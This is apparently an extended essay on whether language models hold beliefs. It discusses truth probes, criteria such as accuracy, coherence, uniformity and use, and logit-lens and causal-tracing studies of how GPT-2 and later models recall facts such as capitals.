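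A probe can mislead because it may supply some of the information itself. A model's activations carry information about which country a prompt mentions, so a flexible probe trained on them could memorise a list of capitals and output "Canberra" when it detects "Australia", even if the model had never learned the capital. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training would reveal this memorisation.

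Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) dealt with a similar problem in a transformer that they trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists never described the board, but the researchers could use probes on the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the probes could have extracted the moves from the activations and computed the board from them, so the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the state the probes had found. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that later researchers traced some of the model's choices to a collection of rules of thumb, so its reasoning about the board may be less orderly than the first results suggested.

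### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) looked for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran these through a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters and trained a probe, a small neural network, to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. To check that the probe hadn't just learned about particular subjects, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth.

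In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B, a larger Meta model, with a seventh set of statements. Their probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. But the original statements included few negations, so the researchers tried the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows how often the probes were right at three late layers, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

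| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None added | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None added | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | None added | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated, about companies | None added | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated, about companies | Scientific facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

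A probe that detected truth would have been about equally accurate on statements with and without "not". A probe that ignored "not" would have labeled roughly 18% of the negated scientific facts correctly, because it would have given each one the same label as the original. The actual probes' accuracy fell between these two levels. Adding some negated statements to the training data raised accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, but only to between 53% and 63%, even though those probes had also trained on the original versions of the test statements. A probe like this might label both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true.

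Burns and colleagues (2022) had taken a different approach, which didn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the loss is 0.16. Changing these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, the probe could at best reveal a model's full beliefs, not its credences.

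Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80% and slightly higher than those of the models' own answers. Accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as today's chat models. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA-30B with simple statements and their negations, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although the loss was close to zero. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. On average, they gave statements without "not" a probability of at least 0.97 and statements with it less than 0.04. Burns and colleagues' procedure for hiding which statements were negated didn't prevent this. Such a probe would give the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 0.99 and its negation 0.01, which is perfectly coherent.

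Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied data would help but wouldn't solve the whole problem. People can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would do nearly as well as a probe for "true". Requiring coherence doesn't rule out the first probe either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to 1. The difference between the probes is important for a system that learned from what people write. If many people write that Sydney is Australia's capital, a probe that detected common opinion might label the mistake as true. Researchers can add misconceptions they know about to the test, but they can't add misconceptions they hold themselves.

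### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets the standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To test accuracy, a researcher checks whether the state correctly marks statements about subjects the model should know, such as well-known capitals. If the state gives degrees of belief, a measure such as the Brier score can replace the count of right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model might have learned from misleading text. They decided against it because true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain a model's success, and because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. They compare their starting point to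 that of someone interpreting an unknown language, who begins by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.

Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. It should mark "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" differently, and treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also handle combined claims coherently, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state wouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

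Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works on different subjects. A researcher could train a probe on statements about cities and apply it unchanged to statements about chemical elements. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this criterion on practical grounds, because a uniform state would let people discover what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense.

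Testing the fourth criterion, use, requires an intervention. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model learns that it is raining and must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If a researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that state. In the Canberra case, the equivalent would be the model booking a flight to Sydney instead of Canberra after the intervention. Use is the hardest of the four criteria to test thoroughly because a researcher needs some idea of the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

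These criteria apply most naturally to a general marker of truth, a state that the network enters when it reads a true statement. Fodor's stored representation doesn't require such a marker. A model could connect Australia with Canberra and use the connection to answer questions without classifying whole statements as true or false. The failure of a truth probe is therefore weaker evidence against a particular belief than it might appear.

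### Better probes and the 2026 test

Later researchers found a likely reason for the trouble with negation. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that models separate true statements from false ones along two directions in the space of activations. One direction separates them for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. The table shows a simplified version.

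| Statement | True? | General direction | Direction that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital | No | −1 | −1 |
| Canberra is not the capital | No | −1 | +1 |
| Sydney is not the capital | Yes | +1 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements can't tell the directions apart. If it relies mainly on the second direction, it will get both negated statements wrong, which could explain why some of the early probes did worse than guessing. Friedman and Duede find it odd that a believer would have a second truth direction that is useful only in some cases. But in this simplified version, the second direction shows whether the statement would be true without "not", and a network might well compute that before applying the negation.

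With the two directions separated, a probe on the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, could distinguish true statements from unambiguous falsehoods with 94% accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result and concludes that a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model can't distinguish true from false. Truth probes also seem to generalise better in larger models. A comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise* describes this result in a comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

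Context complicates the accuracy test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the example of a model that reads "December is not during the winter for New York" and then "In New York, days are shortest in December". If the first sentence sets up an imaginary situation, a sensible reader will treat the second as false. A probe that labelled it false would be inaccurate about the real New York but coherent with the first sentence. For passages of more than one sentence, the paper therefore puts coherence before accuracy. According to the paper, truth probes can be accurate in misleading contexts where asking the model directly fails.

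In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four criteria to models like those used in today's chatbots. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |
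| Coherence | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects |

The results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

This is much stronger evidence than the probes of 2022 and 2023 provided, chiefly because the interventions show that the models use the states. The evidence is still weakest on coherence, the criterion that the early probes failed most clearly. The finding on uniformity also has more than one possible explanation. Training on varied data may have allowed the probes to find a marker that the model uses for every subject, or it may have selected a direction that works fairly well for several different markers.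 Shifting activations along a direction learned from one subject and measuring behaviour on another would help distinguish these explanations.

Truth probes usually read a model's activations after a complete statement. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" supplies the answer, so a successful probe shows that the model represents it as true. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" does not yet contain a statement that could be represented as true. To connect the truth representation with the 0.12 probability for Canberra, a researcher would have to show that the model uses that representation, or something that depends on it, when it completes the sentence.

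### Must a belief aim at the truth?

Hofweber and colleagues, who proposed the Minimal Assent Connection, grant that a base model's internal states may represent the world, but they doubt that any of these representations are beliefs. They say that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Imagining the same thing is not defective for that reason.

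A base model's states have a different standard. Training shapes them to predict text, so whether a state is defective depends only on whether it helps with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues think this holds even if the network builds a detailed model of the world, since an inaccurate but simpler model might predict the text more efficiently. Suppose nearly everyone wrote that Sydney was Australia's capital. A base model that represented Sydney as the capital would be wrong about Australia but not defective as a predictor of text.

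According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model's representations can become beliefs if developers reward truthful answers after the first stage of training, connect the model to a camera so that its states respond to the world, or train it on text deliberately selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for. They admit that the connection to truth may be looser than they need, because human raters reward what they believe to be true and a camera shows how things look.

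Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a related argument, that a system trained only to predict words is a "stochastic parrot" with no model of the world. They reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, just as understanding physics would help it predict the words of a physics textbook. They compare training with natural selection. A toad has internal states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved those states because they helped toads catch flies. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet the toad's states came to represent objects. Training that rewards prediction could likewise select for states that track the world.

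They also cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines how likely each symbol is. For example, a machine might have two hidden modes. In both, the next symbol is equally likely to be A or B, but in one mode the symbol after that always repeats it. An ideal observer who worked out the mode would know something about later symbols that the next-symbol probabilities don't show. Shai and colleagues found that the transformers' activations encoded the ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states, including information about symbols beyond the next one.

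*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to ordinary language models that read such a sequence in a prompt. After a model had read at least 15,000 tokens, the researchers fitted linear probes to 1,000 positions in the sequence and tested them on 4,000 others. The probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities from the residual stream. The researchers also checked whether the activations contained information beyond the next-token probabilities. For one process, Mess3, there is mathematically no such information for a linear probe to find, and the probes found none.

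These experiments are relevant to low-confidence predictions because they show that a next-token distribution can leave out much of what a model's internal state contains. However, the 2026 study fitted a separate probe to each sequence, so it is stronger evidence that the information is present than that the model encodes it the same way across sequences. The sequences also contained no false statements, so predicting them well was almost the same as tracking the hidden state. People's writing about Australia contains mistakes, so predicting it well can differ from tracking what is true.

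Hofweber and colleagues could therefore accept the comparison with toads but reply that a toad goes hungry if it responds to the wrong things, whereas a base model may predict its sources' writing better if it shares their mistakes. But a model can't predict text about Australia well just by adopting the most common mistake, because it has to predict atlases, which name Canberra, as well as confused tourists and lists of popular misconceptions. It could do this efficiently by representing which city is the capital and, separately, who is likely to get it wrong. Training would then have favoured its representation of the capital because that representation was true. Whether real base models work this way is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from fact to fact.

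The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, mainly because the models' behaviour is so sensitive to prompts. So a base model could represent Canberra as Australia's capital without believing that it is, and Hofweber and colleagues can accept this.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a state's history matters. Suppose two developers train identical networks on identical text, which one chose because it was true and the other chose by chance. The networks end up with the same weights and could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria equally well, but according to Hofweber and colleagues only the first may have beliefs. Anyone who follows Fodor in defining belief by its causal role will find this hard to accept, because the states have the same effects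 in both networks. Someone who follows Dretske will find it easier to accept, because on his account it matters why a state came to control behaviour. But Dretske's condition concerns the system's own learning, which was the same in both cases, so even his account wouldn't support distinguishing the networks by their developers' intentions.

### Why behaviour is still needed

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because behaviour provides so little evidence. A bare model only produces probabilities for tokens, and nobody can test its confidence by offering it money for accurate forecasts. But researchers can read and alter every activation. With people, we can watch what they do but have very limited access to their brains.

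Friedman and Duede argue that this access won't identify beliefs unless researchers also observe behaviour in many situations. Their main example is acceptance, Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance affects what a person says, can concern any subject and has to be fairly coherent, so a state of acceptance could do well on the same tests as a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

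A researcher could test this by asking a model to book a refundable flight to Australia's capital and then one that it can't cancel. If the state that marks Canberra as the capital changed with the cost of a mistake while the evidence stayed the same, it would look more like acceptance. The test is less decisive for models than for people, because a model's answers can change with the context for many other reasons. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that some philosophers also think human beliefs are fragmented and that different situations bring out different ones.

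Researchers can also learn what to look for by studying behaviour. Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience: weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals applied to the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

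The objection is convincing against a probe used alone, but less so against the four criteria, because testing for use already means observing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote before agents that search the web, write code and make bookings were common. These agents give researchers much more behaviour to study, while a base model in the middle of a sentence gives them very little. Researchers can change the base model's activations and see whether "Canberra" becomes less likely, but they can't easily raise the stakes or give it a reason to change its answer.

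## Whether probability on function words is doubt about the fact

GPT-2, a family of base models that OpenAI released in 2019, often completes sentences about capitals the way the invented model does. In the podcast episode *When Knowledge Battles Noise in GPT Models*, Arshavir Blackwell describes how the 12-layer version processes "The capital of Finland is". At layer 11, the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, gives "Helsinki" a probability of 46%, more than any other token. In the final layer, "Helsinki" falls behind "the", which becomes the most probable next token.

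The pattern is stronger in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The probability of "Helsinki" reaches nearly 100% at layer 41, but "the" narrowly overtakes it by the end. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris". Blackwell concludes that the model contains the fact, but that common words become more probable than the answer in the layers just before the output.

The same observations have other possible explanations. GPT-2 may be unsure which city is the capital and favour "the" because it suits any of them. Or the 46% may be a product of the logit lens and be weak evidence of what the network had computed.

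### What the last layer does

Blackwell describes only a few prompts. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured the same drop on more prompts. They wrote 15 openings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", and filled each with 15 countries, including Australia but not Finland. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the correct capital's average probability fell from 33% just before the last layer to 5.5% at the output.

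Lv and colleagues traced how the model arrives at the capital. A few attention heads copy the country's name to the final position, so for a while the lens shows "France" as the most likely next token. An MLP layer then shifts the prediction from the country towards its capital. In the last layer, the country and the capital both lose most of their probability, in two steps.

The attention heads act first. Most of them attend to the first token of the prompt, which carries no information about the country, and some copy frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and "a" from it into the final position. This lowers the capital's probability from 32.9% to 13.4%. The MLP layer then lowers it to 5.5%. To find out how, the researchers approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum:

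MLP output ≈ b + Σₕ wₕ × (output of head h) + w × (residual stream entering the layer)

The weights show how far the MLP strengthens or cancels each head's output. The remaining term, b, is what the MLP adds whichever country the prompt names. In the last layer, b pointed towards an average of the whole vocabulary in which frequent words count for more. The researchers then stopped the heads from attending to the first token and subtracted b, which brought the capital's probability back up to 25.9%.

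| Model and prompt | Before the last layer | Output | Output with suppression removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32.9% | 5.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 small, one example first | 74.8% | 31.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-2 small, two examples first | 77.6% | 44.3% | 70.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 46.3% | 29.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama-2-7B (chat) | 70.8% | 76.6% | 87.2% |

The suppression that Lv and colleagues call universal is universal only for the MLP. In the Llama-2 models, the last layer's attention heads made the capital more probable. In the chat model, their effect was larger than the MLP's, so the layer as a whole raised the capital's probability.

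The last layer also lowers the probability of wrong answers. In GPT-2 small, it cut the probability of the country's name from 28.6% to 2.0%, a steeper fall than the capital's. The capital was barely more probable than the country before the layer and almost three times as probable after it. The layer seems to lower the probability of any specific word that is in the lead.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small neuron by neuron. Five neurons that nearly always fire together push the output towards "the", "in", "and" and "a", most clearly at the roughly 11% of tokens where the preceding text gives little clue about what comes next. For each of 20 facts, Balogh also switched off the 20 neurons that a standard method identified as storing it. This raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.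 The push towards function words therefore looks like a response to uncertainty about the next token, which could be uncertainty about the fact, the wording or both.

### Protection against overconfidence

Lv and colleagues attribute the suppression to the way training penalises mistakes. Suppose a model gives "Helsinki" a probability of 0.95 and "the" 0.01, and the text continues with "the". The penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the model had given "the" 0.30, the penalty would have been about 1.2. A last layer that moves some probability from a confident answer to common words therefore reduces the model's largest penalties.

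The explanation is plausible, but it fits doubt about the fact and doubt about the wording equally well. Predicting "Helsinki" incurs a high loss if the writer names Stockholm, and an equally high loss if the writer knows the capital is Helsinki but continues with "is located on the Gulf of Finland". Lv and colleagues also describe their hypothesis about the final MLP as anecdotal, because GPT-2 was the only model for which they had the word frequencies needed to test it.

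The Llama-2 chat model gives the capital a probability of 77%, compared with 29% for the base model. Chat training probably taught the model few new capitals, but it did teach it that people who ask about a capital usually want its name. Much of the probability the base model put on other tokens was therefore probably due to uncertainty about wording. Some of the increase may instead come from the general overconfidence of chat models.

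It is less clear whether newer models behave the same way. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) drew logit-lens curves for ten models from seven families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and found that the curves differed between families. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and began each prompt with six sample answers. A method that boosts tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last raised the original Llama's accuracy from 26% to 32%, left Llama 3's unchanged, and lowered the larger Qwen 2 model's from 44% to 39%.

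Da Silva and colleagues tracked right answers, wrong answers and each layer's top token, so their curves don't measure the push towards function words. But they found that right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer. A city that reaches 46% in a late layer might therefore be wrong, so Blackwell's Helsinki curve alone can't show whether the model knows the answer or is confidently mistaken.

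### What the logit lens can misread

The blog post *interpreting GPT* presented the logit lens as a "simple (if partial)" view of the network. The lens assumes that a middle layer writes information in the form the last layer uses, which may not be true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls the method brittle and reports that it fails on some other model families, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer and was more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

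The original logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. *J-Lens*, a newer method from Anthropic, was meant to correct for changes between layers, but the blog post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's top final prediction.

Because GPT-2's final prediction was "the", that scoring method penalizes a lens that shows "Helsinki" at layer 11, even if the network had computed the capital by then. The tuned lens has a similar problem because it is trained to match the model's final output. It could learn the last layer's usual shift towards common words and apply it at earlier layers, which would hide the drop that Blackwell saw.

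The lens can also miss a layer's effect on the prediction. Lv and colleagues decoded the output of the MLP layer that switches the prediction from the country to the capital, and found a probability of 0% for both words. The layer's output was almost at right angles to both words' vectors, yet adding it to the residual stream changed which word was more probable.

The capital reappears in the real output when the suppression is removed, which establishes that the last layer causes the drop. This doesn't confirm the lens, because the procedure removes most of the last layer's contribution, so the output is bound to resemble what the lens showed one layer earlier. Tests that don't use the lens are needed to determine whether the model was confident of the capital before the drop.

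### Tests that separate wording from doubt

A model that knows the capital but expects different wording should behave differently from one that is unsure of the capital. The table gives the predictions for Finland.

| Test | If the model doubts the fact | If it expects other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue past "the" many times | It names several cities | It names Helsinki almost whenever it names a city |
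| Compare only the names of cities | Helsinki's renormalised share is well below 1 | Helsinki's share is close to 1 |
| First show it examples of one-word answers | All the cities gain, and Helsinki's share stays low | Helsinki takes most of the probability |

The tests use only the output, so their results need not change if the lens misreads the middle layers. But then the lens should be useless for predicting the results. Across many facts, a model would name a city that reached 90% on the lens in a late layer no more reliably than one that reached 20%.

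Blackwell reports only one continuation, "the city of Paris", which is weak evidence. After "the city of", GPT-2 XL might give Paris a probability of 0.95, or 0.40 with Lyon and Marseille almost as likely. A researcher would need these probabilities for many countries.

Comparing only the cities can also show what the last layer does to a model's doubts. In the invented distribution, Canberra's share among the three cities is 50%. Suppose the lens gave one of two readings just before the last layer:

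| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer, case 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Before the last layer, case 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 85% |
| Output | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 50% |

In case 1, the last layer only moves probability from cities to other words, and the model was already undecided about the city. In case 2, the layer also makes Sydney a serious rival to Canberra. Canberra's own probability drops from 0.40 to 0.12 in both cases. Lv and colleagues report the probabilities of the capital and the country but not of rival cities, so we can't tell from their figures which case GPT-2 resembles.

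In GPT-2 small, putting one example such as "The capital of Italy is Rome" before the prompt raised the correct capital from 5.5% to 31.4%, and two examples raised it to 44.3%. The examples concerned other countries, so they gave the model no information about the one in question. Without examples, the model often preferred "safe" words such as "not".

Changing the word order had a similar effect. When the prompts ended in "X's capital is" instead of "the capital of X is", the capital's output probability fell to 1.7%, and in almost every case the lens's top prediction at a late layer was "located". After one or two examples, the difference between the two word orders disappeared. The model's weights were the same throughout, so it can hardly have known less geography when the country came first.

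These results support the wording explanation, but the examples in the prompt may have improved recall as well as showing what sort of word to write. With the examples, an additional attention head moved the country's name to the final position one layer earlier, which left more layers to compute the answer. A researcher could test for improved recall by checking whether the capital's share of the probability on city names also rises.

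So for famous capitals, most of the probability GPT-2 puts on function words is probably not doubt about the fact. This conclusion doesn't extend to facts in general, since BERT-large often chose the wrong answer in Elazar and colleagues' tests even from lists that contained no function words.

### Knowledge that answers don't show

Function words delay an answer only until the model finishes its phrase. Some researchers believe models also have knowledge that they don't express however much they write. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations at the words that state an answer. They reported that a model sometimes encodes the correct answer while writing a wrong one, and used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers to a question.

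Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea an exact definition. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks answers:

K = the share of pairs (one correct answer, one wrong answer) in which the correct answer gets the higher score

The score can be external, computed from the model's token probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

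They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. One external score was the model's probability of writing the answer. Another was its probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after the question and the answer.

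One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
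| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scored higher than every external measure for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external measure, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. If the model had only been spreading probability over function words, a correct answer would have appeared in those attempts.

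The probe itself could have learned a general clue to the answers in training, for instance that a manufacturer's name often appears in the product's name. That clue alone would rank both Volvo answers first. The probe can't have memorised who makes the B58, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 separate questions and checked that these didn't give away the test facts.

The probe could also have learned a different shortcut, recognising the model's first-choice answers. These made up most of the correct answers in its training data, while the wrong ones came from random sampling at a high temperature. But a probe relying on this shortcut would have ranked BMW first. This makes it harder to dismiss the cases in which the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model never wrote.

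Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

### A misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations, tested on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data, separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance.

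But the difference between the logits of "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.89. "YES" was always ahead, and it was usually further ahead when the conclusion was valid. When the researchers used some forms of argument to choose a minimum lead for "YES" and applied it to the others, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They removed the general bias towards "YES" but largely preserved the ranking of the conclusions by logit difference. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

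The bias towards "YES" resembles the bias towards "the". Both can change what the model writes while preserving most of the information about which answer is better, and a few examples undo much of the change. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, which calculates a credence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", Qwen3-0.6B would count as believing all 1,200 conclusions, although its logits distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones fairly well.

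The threshold argument is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on the ranking of the answers to a question, so leaning towards "True" by the same amount for every answer wouldn't change it. They also included the probability of "True" among their external scores, and the probe still did better. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple mazes rather than memory, in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

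Another of their findings casts more doubt on hidden knowledge. When the models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was correct. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these features scored 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. A probe on the activations after 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer, scored 0.76 at predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct. Simple surface features scored only 0.52, but another language model, trained to read the same text, predicted about as well as the probe. A probe that beats chance may therefore be detecting only information that a careful reader could get from the text.

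### What the accounts of belief make of it

On the dispositional view, the 46% at layer 11 doesn't matter in itself. If GPT-2 names Helsinki when it finishes its phrase, when the prompt is reworded and when it is given examples, then "the" masks its disposition to give the right answer. The evidence on famous capitals suggests that this is so. Gemma and the Volvo bus are a harder case, because even 1,000 attempts didn't produce "Volvo Buses". Gemma did give that answer a 0.98 probability of being true, but it gave "BMW Group" the same probability, so it hardly distinguished the right answer from a wrong one. A dispositionalist therefore has little reason to credit Gemma with the belief, whatever the probe shows.

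On the credal view, the best candidate for the credence is again a renormalised share, here Helsinki's share of the probability on cities. The 46% is a poor candidate because the network never computes it, and a researcher gets it only by applying the last step of the computation too early. Leaving out function words doesn't help with the Volvo bus, because Gemma's probability of writing "BMW" and its probability of calling "Volvo Buses" correct would yield incompatible credences. A defender of the credal view needs a reason to prefer one of them.

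The representational view is justified in treating an internal state as a belief only if the network uses that state. Although the last layer overrides "Helsinki" at the word "is", the earlier state could still have an effect, because attention heads at later words can read from that position. To test this, a researcher could have GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of France is the city of" while replacing the late-layer activations at "is" with those from the sentence about Finland. If the model then wrote "Helsinki", it would be using the overridden state. If it still wrote "Paris", it would have computed the answer again from "France", and the state at "is" would be a poor candidate for the belief.

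The accounts could conflict if the same kind of intervention were run on Gekhman and colleagues' models. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction might change which answers a model accepted and which company it chose to order parts from, but never which company it named. A representationalist could then say the model believes Volvo makes the bus, while a dispositionalist would call this in-between believing. If the shift changed nothing the model did, the probe would have detected information about the bus that need not count as a belief on any of the three accounts.

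## What causal tracing finds when the right answer has low probability

Many claims about where a language model stores a fact go back to an experiment on the 48-layer base model GPT-2 XL. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing. They disrupted the model's input at the name of a sentence's subject, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. The right answer had an average probability of only 27.0% before the disruption, so the experiment partly concerns answers the model was far from sure to write.

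### Three runs of the same sentence

One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, which usually makes the model fail to predict the right answer. The last run starts with the same noise, but the researchers restore the clean state at one token and one layer, then let the network compute everything after that point as usual. They repeat this run for every combination of token and layer.

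Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The table gives the averages over 1,000 facts.

| Run | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% |
| Corrupted | 8.47% |
| State restored at the subject's last token, around layer 15 | 15.0% |
| State restored at the subject's last token, at the best layer for each fact | 19.5% |

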